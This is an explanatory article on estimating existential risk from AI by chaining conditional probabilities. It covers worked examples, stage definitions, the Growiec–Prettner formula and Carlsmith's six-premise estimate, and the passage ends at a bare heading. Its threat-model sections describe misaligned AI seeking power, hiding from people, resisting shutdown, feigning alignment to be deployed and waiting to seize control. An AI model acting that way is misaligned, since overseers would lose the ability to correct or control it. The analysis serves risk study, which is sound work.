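# Estimating existential risk from AI by multiplying conditional probabilities

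## What is multiplied: conditional probabilities along a path to catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or other permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. This includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. People who work on the subject often give their estimate of this risk as a single probability, called P(doom). In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list estimates ranging from 0%, from the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

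Some people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, while others divide the path to catastrophe into stages, estimate the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The result is a chained estimate. The calculation is simple but easy to misapply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known example, which has six stages.

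### Degrees of belief

In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of P(doom), opens with Graunt as a contrast to AI risk, because nobody has records of past AI catastrophes to count.

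An analyst instead reports a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief, which is usually defined through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out a version in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If you think 9p is the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, your degree of belief is 9%.

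Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect the winnings. The same entry reports that a man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds. We can avoid this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

Two people can hold different degrees of belief given the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake. Probability theory mostly constrains how one person's probabilities fit together, and the chain rule is one of those constraints.

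### The chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Mathematicians write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A, and the standard definition is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 3/6. So the probability that it landed on 1, given that it landed odd, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

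Multiply both sides of the definition by P(A) and it becomes a recipe for the probability that two things both happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For a third event, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the recipe again. Four events give

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

This is the chain rule. To see that it is exact, write every conditional factor as its ratio. Each numerator cancels against the next denominator, and the only thing left standing is the probability that all four events happen. (No event that appears as a condition may have probability zero, or the ratio has no meaning.)

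That derivation does not require the events to be independent. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The stages of an AI catastrophe are surely not independent, but their conditional probabilities can still be multiplied because they already account for the dependence. Independence is required only when multiplying *unconditional* probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D), which works for coin tosses but not for cards drawn without replacement. The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a full pack is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725. Using 4/52 for all four draws gives 1 in 28,561, which is more than nine times too high.

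### A four-stage example

Here is a chain with made-up numbers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

- **Arrival:** AGI exists by 2050. Probability 90%.
- **Misalignment:** the AGI pursues aims its developers did not intend, including power over people. Probability 40%, given arrival.
- **Decisive advantage:** the misaligned AI, or a group of such AIs, reaches a position from which people can no longer stop or correct it. Probability 30%, given misalignment.
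- **Terminal outcome:** the loss of control becomes an existential catastrophe. Probability 80%, given decisive advantage.

The estimate counts a catastrophe only if the whole chain happens by 2050. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0864, or about 8.6%. A tree shows how the remaining probability is divided among the other outcomes. Each percentage on the left is conditional on reaching its fork, and each percentage on the right is a share of the original 100%.

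```
Start
├─ 10%  no AGI by 2050 ........................ 10.0%
└─ 90%  AGI by 2050
   ├─ 60%  not misaligned ..................... 54.0%
   └─ 40%  misaligned
      ├─ 70%  no decisive advantage ........... 25.2%
      └─ 30%  decisive advantage
         ├─ 20%  no existential catastrophe ...  2.2%
         └─ 80%  existential catastrophe ......  8.6%
```

More than half of the probability leaves the path at the second fork, where AGI arrives but is not misaligned. Another quarter leaves at the third, where people have built a misaligned AGI but can still correct it. The four exits together account for 91.4%, the probability that this particular path is not completed by 2050. An incomplete path does not mean that all goes well, since the top branch, for example, includes worlds where AGI arrives in 2051.

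Analysts are most likely to go wrong on a figure like the 30%, which is the probability that a misaligned AI gains a decisive advantage, given that AGI has arrived and is misaligned. To estimate it, the analyst has to imagine that world, along with whatever else would probably be true there, such as safety methods having failed. An analyst who instead estimates the probability from today's standpoint should get 10.8% on these numbers (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3), which already includes the doubts about arrival and misalignment. Using 10.8% in place of the 30% counts those doubts twice and lowers the total from 8.6% to 3.1%. Making the same mistake at the second and fourth stages as well lowers the total to 0.3%, which is nearly thirty times too small.

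The chain rule can also be used to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who accepts all four stage numbers but, when asked directly, puts the chance of the whole path at 2% has contradicted himself. The standard argument that this matters is the Dutch book argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and who bets accordingly, can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument doesn't show which number is wrong. The 40% for misalignment may be too high, or the 2% may be a guess that ignored most of what the person knew. Passing the check doesn't make an estimate good either, because unreasonable numbers can still be consistent with each other.

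### Why analysts split the question

Splitting an estimate into stages takes more work than naming a probability for the final outcome directly, but it lets people disagree about one stage at a time. Carlsmith gives numbers for a similar reason. He asks readers to hold them "very lightly", but gives them because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" communicates less and makes disagreement harder to pursue.

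A second analyst thinks AGI by 2050 is unlikely but would be very dangerous, and assigns 30% to arrival, 60% to misalignment, 60% to decisive advantage and 80% to the terminal outcome. The product is again 8.64%, even though the two analysts disagree about nearly every stage. Convincing evidence that AGI was five years away would barely change the first analyst's total but would greatly increase the second's. Two totals can also be far apart because of disagreement about a single stage. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) gives examples of questions that could produce such a gap: whether large language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and whether superintelligence is hard to align. An expert on one of these questions may have nothing useful to say about the others.

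Splitting an estimate into parts also lets a reader change some of them and keep the rest. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and separately a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. A reader who thinks those dates are too early can change them and keep the 20%. Alexander invites readers to fill in their own numbers, and Carlsmith encourages anyone with a different forecast of AI progress to use it instead.

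The reason I would expect to matter most in practice is that splitting brings hidden requirements into view.

People who answer a single question such as "will AI take over?" can easily overlook what a takeover would require. Carlsmith notes that an AI that seeks power still has to get it and keep it, which may mean finding computing power and money, hiding from people who are looking for it, breaking into systems protected by the defences of that time, and getting human labour or automated factories to do physical work. An analyst who has to estimate the probability of a decisive advantage will at least notice that these are open questions. Carlsmith argues more generally that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many conditions must be met. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has the opposite worry. He holds that long lists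 of stages tend to lead people to probabilities that are far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

The technique is much older than concern about AI. Physicists call it Fermi estimation, after Enrico Fermi. An exercise associated with him is to estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago from the city's population, the share of households with a piano, how often a piano needs tuning and how many a tuner can manage in a year. The closest relative is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Its fractions are conditional, like the stages above. One, for example, is the share of *life-bearing* planets on which intelligence evolves. Unlike a chained estimate of AI risk, which concerns a single course of history, the Drake equation gives an expected count across billions of stars, and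 astronomers have since measured some of its factors.

### By a date, ever, or given AGI

The 8.6% in the example is a total risk by a date. It already includes the possibility that AGI does not arrive in time. Many people who talk about P(doom) have a different quantity in mind, the risk on the assumption that AGI does arrive, and the example yields that one by division:

P(doom | AGI by 2050) = 8.64% / 90% = 9.6%

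Multiplying the last three stages, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, also gives 9.6%. This is close to the 8.64% total only because the first analyst is so confident that AGI will arrive. The second analyst puts arrival at 30%, so the total is still 8.64%, but the risk given AGI is 28.8%, which is the figure that matters for deciding whether to build it.

P(doom) ever, with no deadline, is a third quantity. It can't be lower than P(doom) by 2050 and will usually be higher, because it also includes catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2050 and takeovers that begin before 2050 but finish later. The 9.6% is still subject to the 2050 deadline, so an AGI built in 2049 has about a year to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith likewise notes that his total for 2070 would rise with a later date or on the assumption that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

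In conversation, people call all of these quantities P(doom). King lists P(doom) within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, given AGI, and given superintelligence, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. People also define "doom" differently. A commenter under King's post imagines two people who both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction much less so. One counts disempowerment as doom and answers 90%, while the other counts only extinction and answers 5%, so they mistakenly think they disagree about the facts. Grey and Segerie note that many of the experts whose numbers they list give no timeframe, so differences between these numbers may reflect different questions as much as different beliefs.

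Whether a policy appears to help can depend on whether the estimate is of P(doom) ever or P(doom) by a given date. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts P(doom) at 20% and the chance of a well-designed American and Chinese pause on AI development at 40%. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause would lower P(doom) to 12%, if a pause removed all the risk and worlds without one were no more dangerous than average. Alexander rejects both assumptions. He thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, and that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries, for which "p(doom) calculations don't give points". That is true of P(doom) ever, but a pause that held until 2051 would get full credit in an estimate of P(doom) by 2050.

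## Where the path is cut into stages, and what the cuts leave out

An analyst has to define each stage as well as choose a deadline. Two people who define "misaligned" differently can give that stage very different probabilities even if they expect the same future.

Defining a stage more loosely makes it more likely. It also includes milder cases, which are less likely to end in catastrophe, so the probability of some later stage should fall. An analyst who changes the definition has to change both probabilities.

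### Arrival

Carlsmith sets a fairly low bar for dangerous AI. It has to outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, and it has to make plans and understand what power would do for it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a higher bar. They define transformative AI as machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. The forecasts they collect for its arrival range from 2027 to 2047.

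Even small differences in wording can change an estimate. Carlsmith cites figures from 2017 in which AI experts estimated the probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The median was over 30% or over 50%, depending on how the question was worded. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, which sounds nearly identical, the median was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith puts little weight on these numbers.

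Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that AI passes a low bar by 2050 and a 60% chance that it passes a high one. Only AI above the high bar can cause a catastrophe, and if such AI exists, there is a 15% chance that it will.

- **High bar:** 0.6 × 0.15 = 9%.
- **Low bar:** AI passes the high bar in only two-thirds of the worlds where it passes the low one (60/90), so the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 10%, and 0.9 × 0.10 = 9%.

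An analyst who lowers the bar but forgets to change the 15% gets 13.5%. Keeping the high bar has the opposite problem if weaker AI can also cause a catastrophe, because the chain then leaves those catastrophes out.

Carlsmith deliberately sets his capability threshold low. He warns that his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and that readers should remember this when they assign the later probabilities. He knows of no capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

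### Misalignment

Carlsmith's chain counts only misaligned *power-seeking*. It leaves out incompetence, such as an AI losing money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price. Carlsmith would call that AI misaligned only if the fault lay in its objectives, for example if it was trying to do something other than make money. The chain also leaves out misaligned AIs that don't seek power, because they may pose no existential risk. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. People could be badly hurt, but the AI isn't trying to gain computing power or to stop anyone from replacing it.

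Carlsmith also distinguishes two standards of alignment. A fully aligned AI would not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible situation, while a practically aligned AI doesn't do so in the situations it actually meets. He expects the full standard to be very difficult to reach, but finds it much harder to judge how difficult the practical one is.

The choice between them can double the estimate for misalignment. The four-stage example in the previous section gave misalignment 40% and decisive advantage 30%. Suppose that AGI would fail the full standard in 80% of the worlds where it exists, and that in half of those it meets a situation that sets it off, which gives the 40%. If the analyst enters 80% instead, the 30% for decisive advantage has to fall to 15%, because an AI that never meets such a situation never tries to take over. The product of the two stages is 12% either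 way.

Growiec and Prettner judge alignment by whether the AI's goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders is aligned by Carlsmith's definition but misaligned by theirs.

### Decisive advantage

"Loss of control" can refer to anything from a nuisance to extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides it into three grades:

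- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

If a chain uses the bounded grade, the probability at this stage is high and the one at the last stage should be low, since people recover from many of these events. If it uses the strict grade, the last probability should be close to 1, because the definition already includes extinction. Multiplying by a further 50% for "and it turns out to be existential" would count the same doubt twice.

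Carlsmith uses two thresholds. The first is power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, and the second is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The first is far lower. He equates $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

The definition should also make clear who holds the advantage. Carlsmith counts scenarios in which many AIs compete with one another and people are left out, as well as the more commonly discussed scenario in which a single AI comes to dominate the world. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person rules the world. A chain that requires one dominant AI will give a lower probability at this stage and will leave out every catastrophe in which several AIs share control.

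Some outcomes fall between people keeping control and losing it entirely. For example, people might be unable to remove a misaligned AI and end up sharing power with it. Carlsmith thinks this situation would already be dire, since an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep expanding. But people would still have some control, so an analyst has to decide whether to count it.

### Terminal outcome

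Grey and Segerie report that "doom" can also mean the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for calculating its probability. Whether an analyst counts collapse, disempowerment or only extinction can affect the estimate more than any forecast about AI.

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* includes the AI safety researcher's estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He gives an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Counting only takeovers that kill most people within that period therefore halves the estimate.

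Counting only extinction would lower the estimate further. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but that "literal human extinction seems unlikely". In the four-stage example, the first three stages multiply to 10.8%. An analyst who counts disempowerment and uses Carlsmith's 95% for the last stage gets 10.3%, while one who counts only extinction, and thinks it follows one takeover in ten, gets 1.1%.

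Part of this stage is a value judgement. Carlsmith treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the *value* of the futures realistically open to human civilisation, so someone could accept that AI will permanently disempower humanity and still deny that this is a catastrophe. They might think that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same good goals, or that the AIs would be conscious and happy and build something worthwhile. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence leads to morality. He says an AI built to lose at chess won't start trying to win just because it has become smarter. He also limits his claim to disempowerment that people did not choose, and allows that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right.

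Defining catastrophe by value also has odd consequences. Carlsmith notes that if any large drop in the expected value of the future counts, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe.

Disempowerment is just as hard to define without values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that calling it existential requires deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Evidence about AI will not resolve disagreements over these questions, but an analyst can at least keep them separate by reporting the probability of permanent disempowerment before multiplying by the last factor.

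### Changing the order

Carlsmith asks first whether AI is misaligned and then whether it disempowers people, while Growiec and Prettner ask first whether AI takes over and then whether it is misaligned. The chain rule allows both orders, because P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) both equal P(A and B), but the individual factors change with the order.

In the same example, assuming that AGI has arrived, it is misaligned with probability 40% and takes over in 30% of those cases, which gives 12%. If people would also voluntarily hand control to half of all *aligned* AGIs, because they are fast and cheap, that adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so an AI ends up in control 42% of the time. It is misaligned in 12/42 of those cases, or 29%. The product, 42% × 29%, is still 12%, but the factor for misalignment has fallen from 40% to 29% even though AGI is as likely to be misaligned as before.

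If people would hand control to only 5% of aligned AGIs, an AI ends up in control 15% of the time and is misaligned in 80% of those cases, so the probability of a misaligned AI in control is 12%. An analyst who reverses the order of these two stages but leaves the probability of misalignment at 40% wrongly gets 16.8% when handovers are frequent and 6% when they are rare.

Most people will probably find it easier to follow the order of events. Developers train an AI before it can take over, so the first question is what goals the training produces and the second is what the AI does with them. Growiec and Prettner's order suits their economic argument that companies will give decisions to AI to cut costs, and that those who keep people involved will lose to competitors. That pressure exists whether or not the AI is aligned. But with this order, the analyst has to account for takeover being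 evidence about alignment. Takeover makes alignment more likely if people hand power only to AIs they have good reason to trust, and less likely if most takeovers are by force.

### Trouble after a friendly takeover

Growiec and Prettner also add a path that Carlsmith's chain doesn't have. Their formula uses four probabilities:

- **p1:** transformative AI emerges within a chosen period.
- **p2:** AI takes over, given that it emerges. It makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
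- **p3:** the AI's goals are misaligned with long-run human flourishing, given a takeover.
- **p4:** the AI is not corrigible, given that it took over with well-aligned goals. This means that it can't correct its goals when they turn out to be mistaken or circumstances change.

The probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

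The first term is the familiar chain, in which the AI is misaligned from the start. The second term covers an AI that starts out friendly. It might, for example, make the economy grow so fast that it causes severe climate change, and then resist when people want to change course. Writing the formula as p1·p2·[1 − (1 − p3)(1 − p4)] shows its assumption that people are safe after a takeover only if the AI is both aligned and corrigible.

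With all four probabilities at 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the other is 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Growiec and Prettner call this scenario "Radically Agnostic". It is one of nine they use to illustrate the formula, with totals from 0.01% to 95%. They know of no experts who have estimated p1 to p4, so they chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's published P(doom). They warn readers not to attribute the stage values to those people. Five of the scenarios are below, with the two terms calculated separately.

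| Scenario | Published figure | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Misaligned from the start | Friendly at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | over 80% (Dan Hendrycks) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77.0% | 7.7% | 85% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25.2% | 22.7% | 48% |
| Radically Agnostic | 20% (Yoshua Bengio) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
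| Machines of Loving Grace | 10–25% (Dario Amodei) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 10–20% (Elon Musk) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15% |

The match with the published figures is no evidence for the stage values, since countless sets of four numbers would give the same total. The table does illustrate how much the extra path can matter to someone who thinks AI will probably be aligned. In the last row, which represents that view, including the path nearly doubles the total.

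The formula gives a higher answer because it treats two steps as certain. It assumes that a misaligned takeover leads to doom, so it has no separate terminal stage. It also assumes that something will go wrong later on the friendly-at-first path, since p4 is only the probability that the AI can't be corrected. If the chance of something going wrong within the period were 50%, that path in the last row would fall from 7.2% to 3.6%. The formula also puts existential risk from AI at zero if there is no takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the true total higher.

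### Catastrophes that people recover from

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, divide the path by how bad the damage is. They start with the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and then ask whether it leads to a permanent endpoint: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or permanent disempowerment. Write C for the catastrophe, E for any of the endpoints, and Q for the probability of avoiding all of them given the catastrophe. Then

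P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and Q is 90%, so the first term is 20% × 10%, or 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of reaching a permanent endpoint without such a catastrophe, the total risk is 5%, and the chain leaves out most of it.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for the product in the first term, which they call "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof". It holds whatever the numbers are. Even with a number for P(C), one would still need a separate argument for why people would fail to recover. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed global institutions would not kill everyone without some further mechanism.

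Permanence also complicates an estimate with a deadline. If civilisation collapses in 2045 and hasn't recovered by 2050, it may still recover later. An estimate of P(doom) by 2050 therefore includes a prediction about whether civilisation would recover after that date.

The separate factors can mislead people about policy too. In the example, the 20% chance of catastrophe consists of an 18% chance of one that people recover from and a 2% chance of a permanent one. Suppose a safety measure prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes but only a tenth of the permanent ones. The chance of catastrophe falls to 10.8%, but the chance that a catastrophe is permanent rises from 10% to about 17%. Someone who looked only at the last factor would think the measure had backfired, although the risk from this branch fell from 2% to 1.8%.

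### Why the product is a lower bound

A chain covers only catastrophes in which every stage happens. The full formula is

P(doom) = P(doom and every stage happens) + P(doom and at least one stage is skipped)

The product is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by the path described. Other paths can only add to the total, so the product is a lower bound on P(doom), and equals it only if there are no other paths.

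The missing term may be large, judging by Christiano's figures. He gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounts for 22 points of that. Another 9 are for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and the remaining 15 are for other ways of ruining the future. A chain that ended in takeover would capture less than half of the risk he estimates, even if it used his own estimate for every stage.

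Carlsmith says his premises give a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to, or deploy it by accident. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two to his total of about 5% for such cases. The adjusted total still excludes human misuse and any misalignment that doesn't involve seeking power.

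Using fewer stages leaves out fewer catastrophes. Carlsmith also gives a three-stage version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, that doesn't require strong incentives to build the AI. Every catastrophe that fits his six stages also fits these three, so the shorter chain should give a total at least as high, but it gives 4.6% while the longer one gives 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%, and the difference is tiny compared with his uncertainty, but it illustrates that people's stage estimates are rarely consistent to the last percentage point.

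The lower bound also depends on the stage probabilities being right. If the analyst puts misalignment at 40% and the right number is 10%, the product may be well above P(doom). "It's only a lower bound" is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks the chain includes every danger, but not to someone who thinks its numbers are too high. Listing ways to survive gives an upper bound instead, an approach Vredenburgh (2025) discusses in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*.

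Human misuse is the most obvious omission. AI that helps a terrorist group or a government commit mass murder may be doing what its user asked, so the catastrophe need not involve misalignment. An analyst can estimate the risk from misuse separately and add it to the chain's result, but some scenarios could be counted twice. For example, a war fought with AI weapons might give a misaligned AI its chance to take over. If the misuse estimate is 5% and the chain gives 9%, the total is 14% only if no scenario is included in both.

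The stages also leave out AI below the capability threshold. A fairly limited system could matter a great deal if many institutions relied on it and it failed everywhere at once. Sienicki and Sienicki think this is worth studying, but they don't claim it shows that moderately capable AI could end humanity. The case for adding a lot to the risk estimate is weaker for such systems than for misuse, and it depends on how low the analyst set the capability threshold in the arrival stage.

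### Losing control without a decisive moment

A gradual route is the hardest to fit into a chain. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this overlooks a class of danger, and distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. In decisive risk, one superintelligent AI spreads its influence rapidly through every important system, and each gain in power makes it harder to stop. In accumulative risk, many AI systems each do limited damage to different parts of society. The damage builds up and the parts weaken one another, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

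Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI gains a decisive advantage, so a chain that requires one assigns this story a probability of zero.

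One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid-19. Interconnection is a good reason to expect damage to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect the permanent damage that makes a catastrophe existential.

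Kasirzadeh's story ends in a visible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a quieter possibility, in which people hand one decision after another to AI because it decides better or more cheaply. Each step may be reasonable, but people eventually lose the knowledge and institutions they would need to take the decisions back, even though they are still numerous, prosperous and formally in charge. If they can never recover their influence, they have been permanently disempowered without an ordinary catastrophe.

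Growiec and Prettner's formula can cover some gradual handovers of power, because their definition of takeover allows people to give up power voluntarily. But their model measures time from "the moment of AI takeover", and a gradual handover may have no such moment. To include such a handover in an estimate of P(doom) by 2050, an analyst would have to decide how much influence people must have lost by then, and how sure we must be that they can't get it back.

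## Carlsmith's six-stage estimate and the reviewers who redid it

Carlsmith published his report in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. He gave each premise a probability and a few paragraphs of reasons, so readers can see how he reached his total of about 5%. Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to supply their own probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

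These stage values date from 2021 to 2023, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Some of the people who gave them would probably give different numbers now.

### APS systems

All six premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have *advanced* capability, agentic *planning* and *strategic* awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, which is the fairly low bar described in the previous section.

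A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does this, but a thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan only because a user asked for one.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as people can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board.

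Several programs can together make up one APS system, even if none of them is an APS system alone. Carlsmith's example is a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One program generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plans into tasks.

Planning and strategic awareness matter because Carlsmith's argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. A system that doesn't plan, or doesn't understand how power would help it, has no such reason to seek power.

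### The six premises

| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
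| **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines was Carlsmith's own forecast. He drew on work by colleagues, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a reference point and extrapolated trends in machine learning. Her model put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. At the time, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first AGI would arrive in 2038. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

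Carlsmith expected incentives to build AI with planning and strategic awareness mainly because these abilities are useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world, and an AI that can't do that can't do much of the work. He gave less weight to the possibility that training planners might be the cheapest way to get AI that can do many tasks, or that planning might emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it. He counts both as incentives, reasoning that if people want tables and the cheapest tables are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables.

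The 80% is therefore not the chance that somebody will try to build an APS system. The other 20% mostly covers worlds in which specialised systems do nearly all the work and APS systems are not especially useful. Carlsmith thought people had a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, writing complex code might have seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 nobody knew whether systems like GPT-3 planned at all.

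Alignment difficulty is a comparison. A developer may find it hard to build an APS system that is practically aligned, meaning that it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets. That matters less if misaligned systems are so obviously bad that nobody wants to deploy them. Carlsmith saw two main obstacles to controlling what a system wants:

- Developers train AI on a measurable proxy for what they want, and a system that pushes the proxy far enough may break its connection with the real goal.
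- Training finds systems that score well, but a system can score well without caring about whatever the score was supposed to measure.

He stayed at 40% because he also saw ways developers might cope. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. An AI that pretends to be aligned has to care about being deployed, gain enough from it, and fool people who are looking for this kind of deception. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many other problems, and he expected the threat of lawsuits and regulation to make companies cautious. But a misaligned system might be so profitable that its developers convince themselves they can control it, or deploy it knowingly because a competitor is about to deploy one.

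His 65% for high-impact failures depends heavily on the earlier premises. If people have strong incentives to build these systems, and the misaligned ones are much easier to build and still look attractive, some will probably be deployed. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to go first and put pressure on the rest, and the world's handling of climate change made him pessimistic about international coordination. He left a 35% chance of avoiding such failures partly because there might be *warning shots*, smaller failures that alert people to the danger in time. The systems might also be too limited to do so much damage, and almost everyone involved would want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

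Even a disaster on that scale would fall far short of permanently disempowering nearly everyone. People would respond by recalling products, passing laws and perhaps banning whole categories of AI. Carlsmith noted that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, possibly too much, and that people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures. Safe systems might be more expensive or less capable than unsafe ones, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, until it had a good chance of taking power. Considering all this, Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance of disempowerment given such a disaster.

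Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about the last premise. He gave it 95% because he believed unintended and permanent disempowerment would very likely destroy most of the value of humanity's future.

He also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. The second was that he discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but didn't say by how much, so a reader who doesn't share them can't remove their effect from his estimate.

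### From 5% to more than 10%

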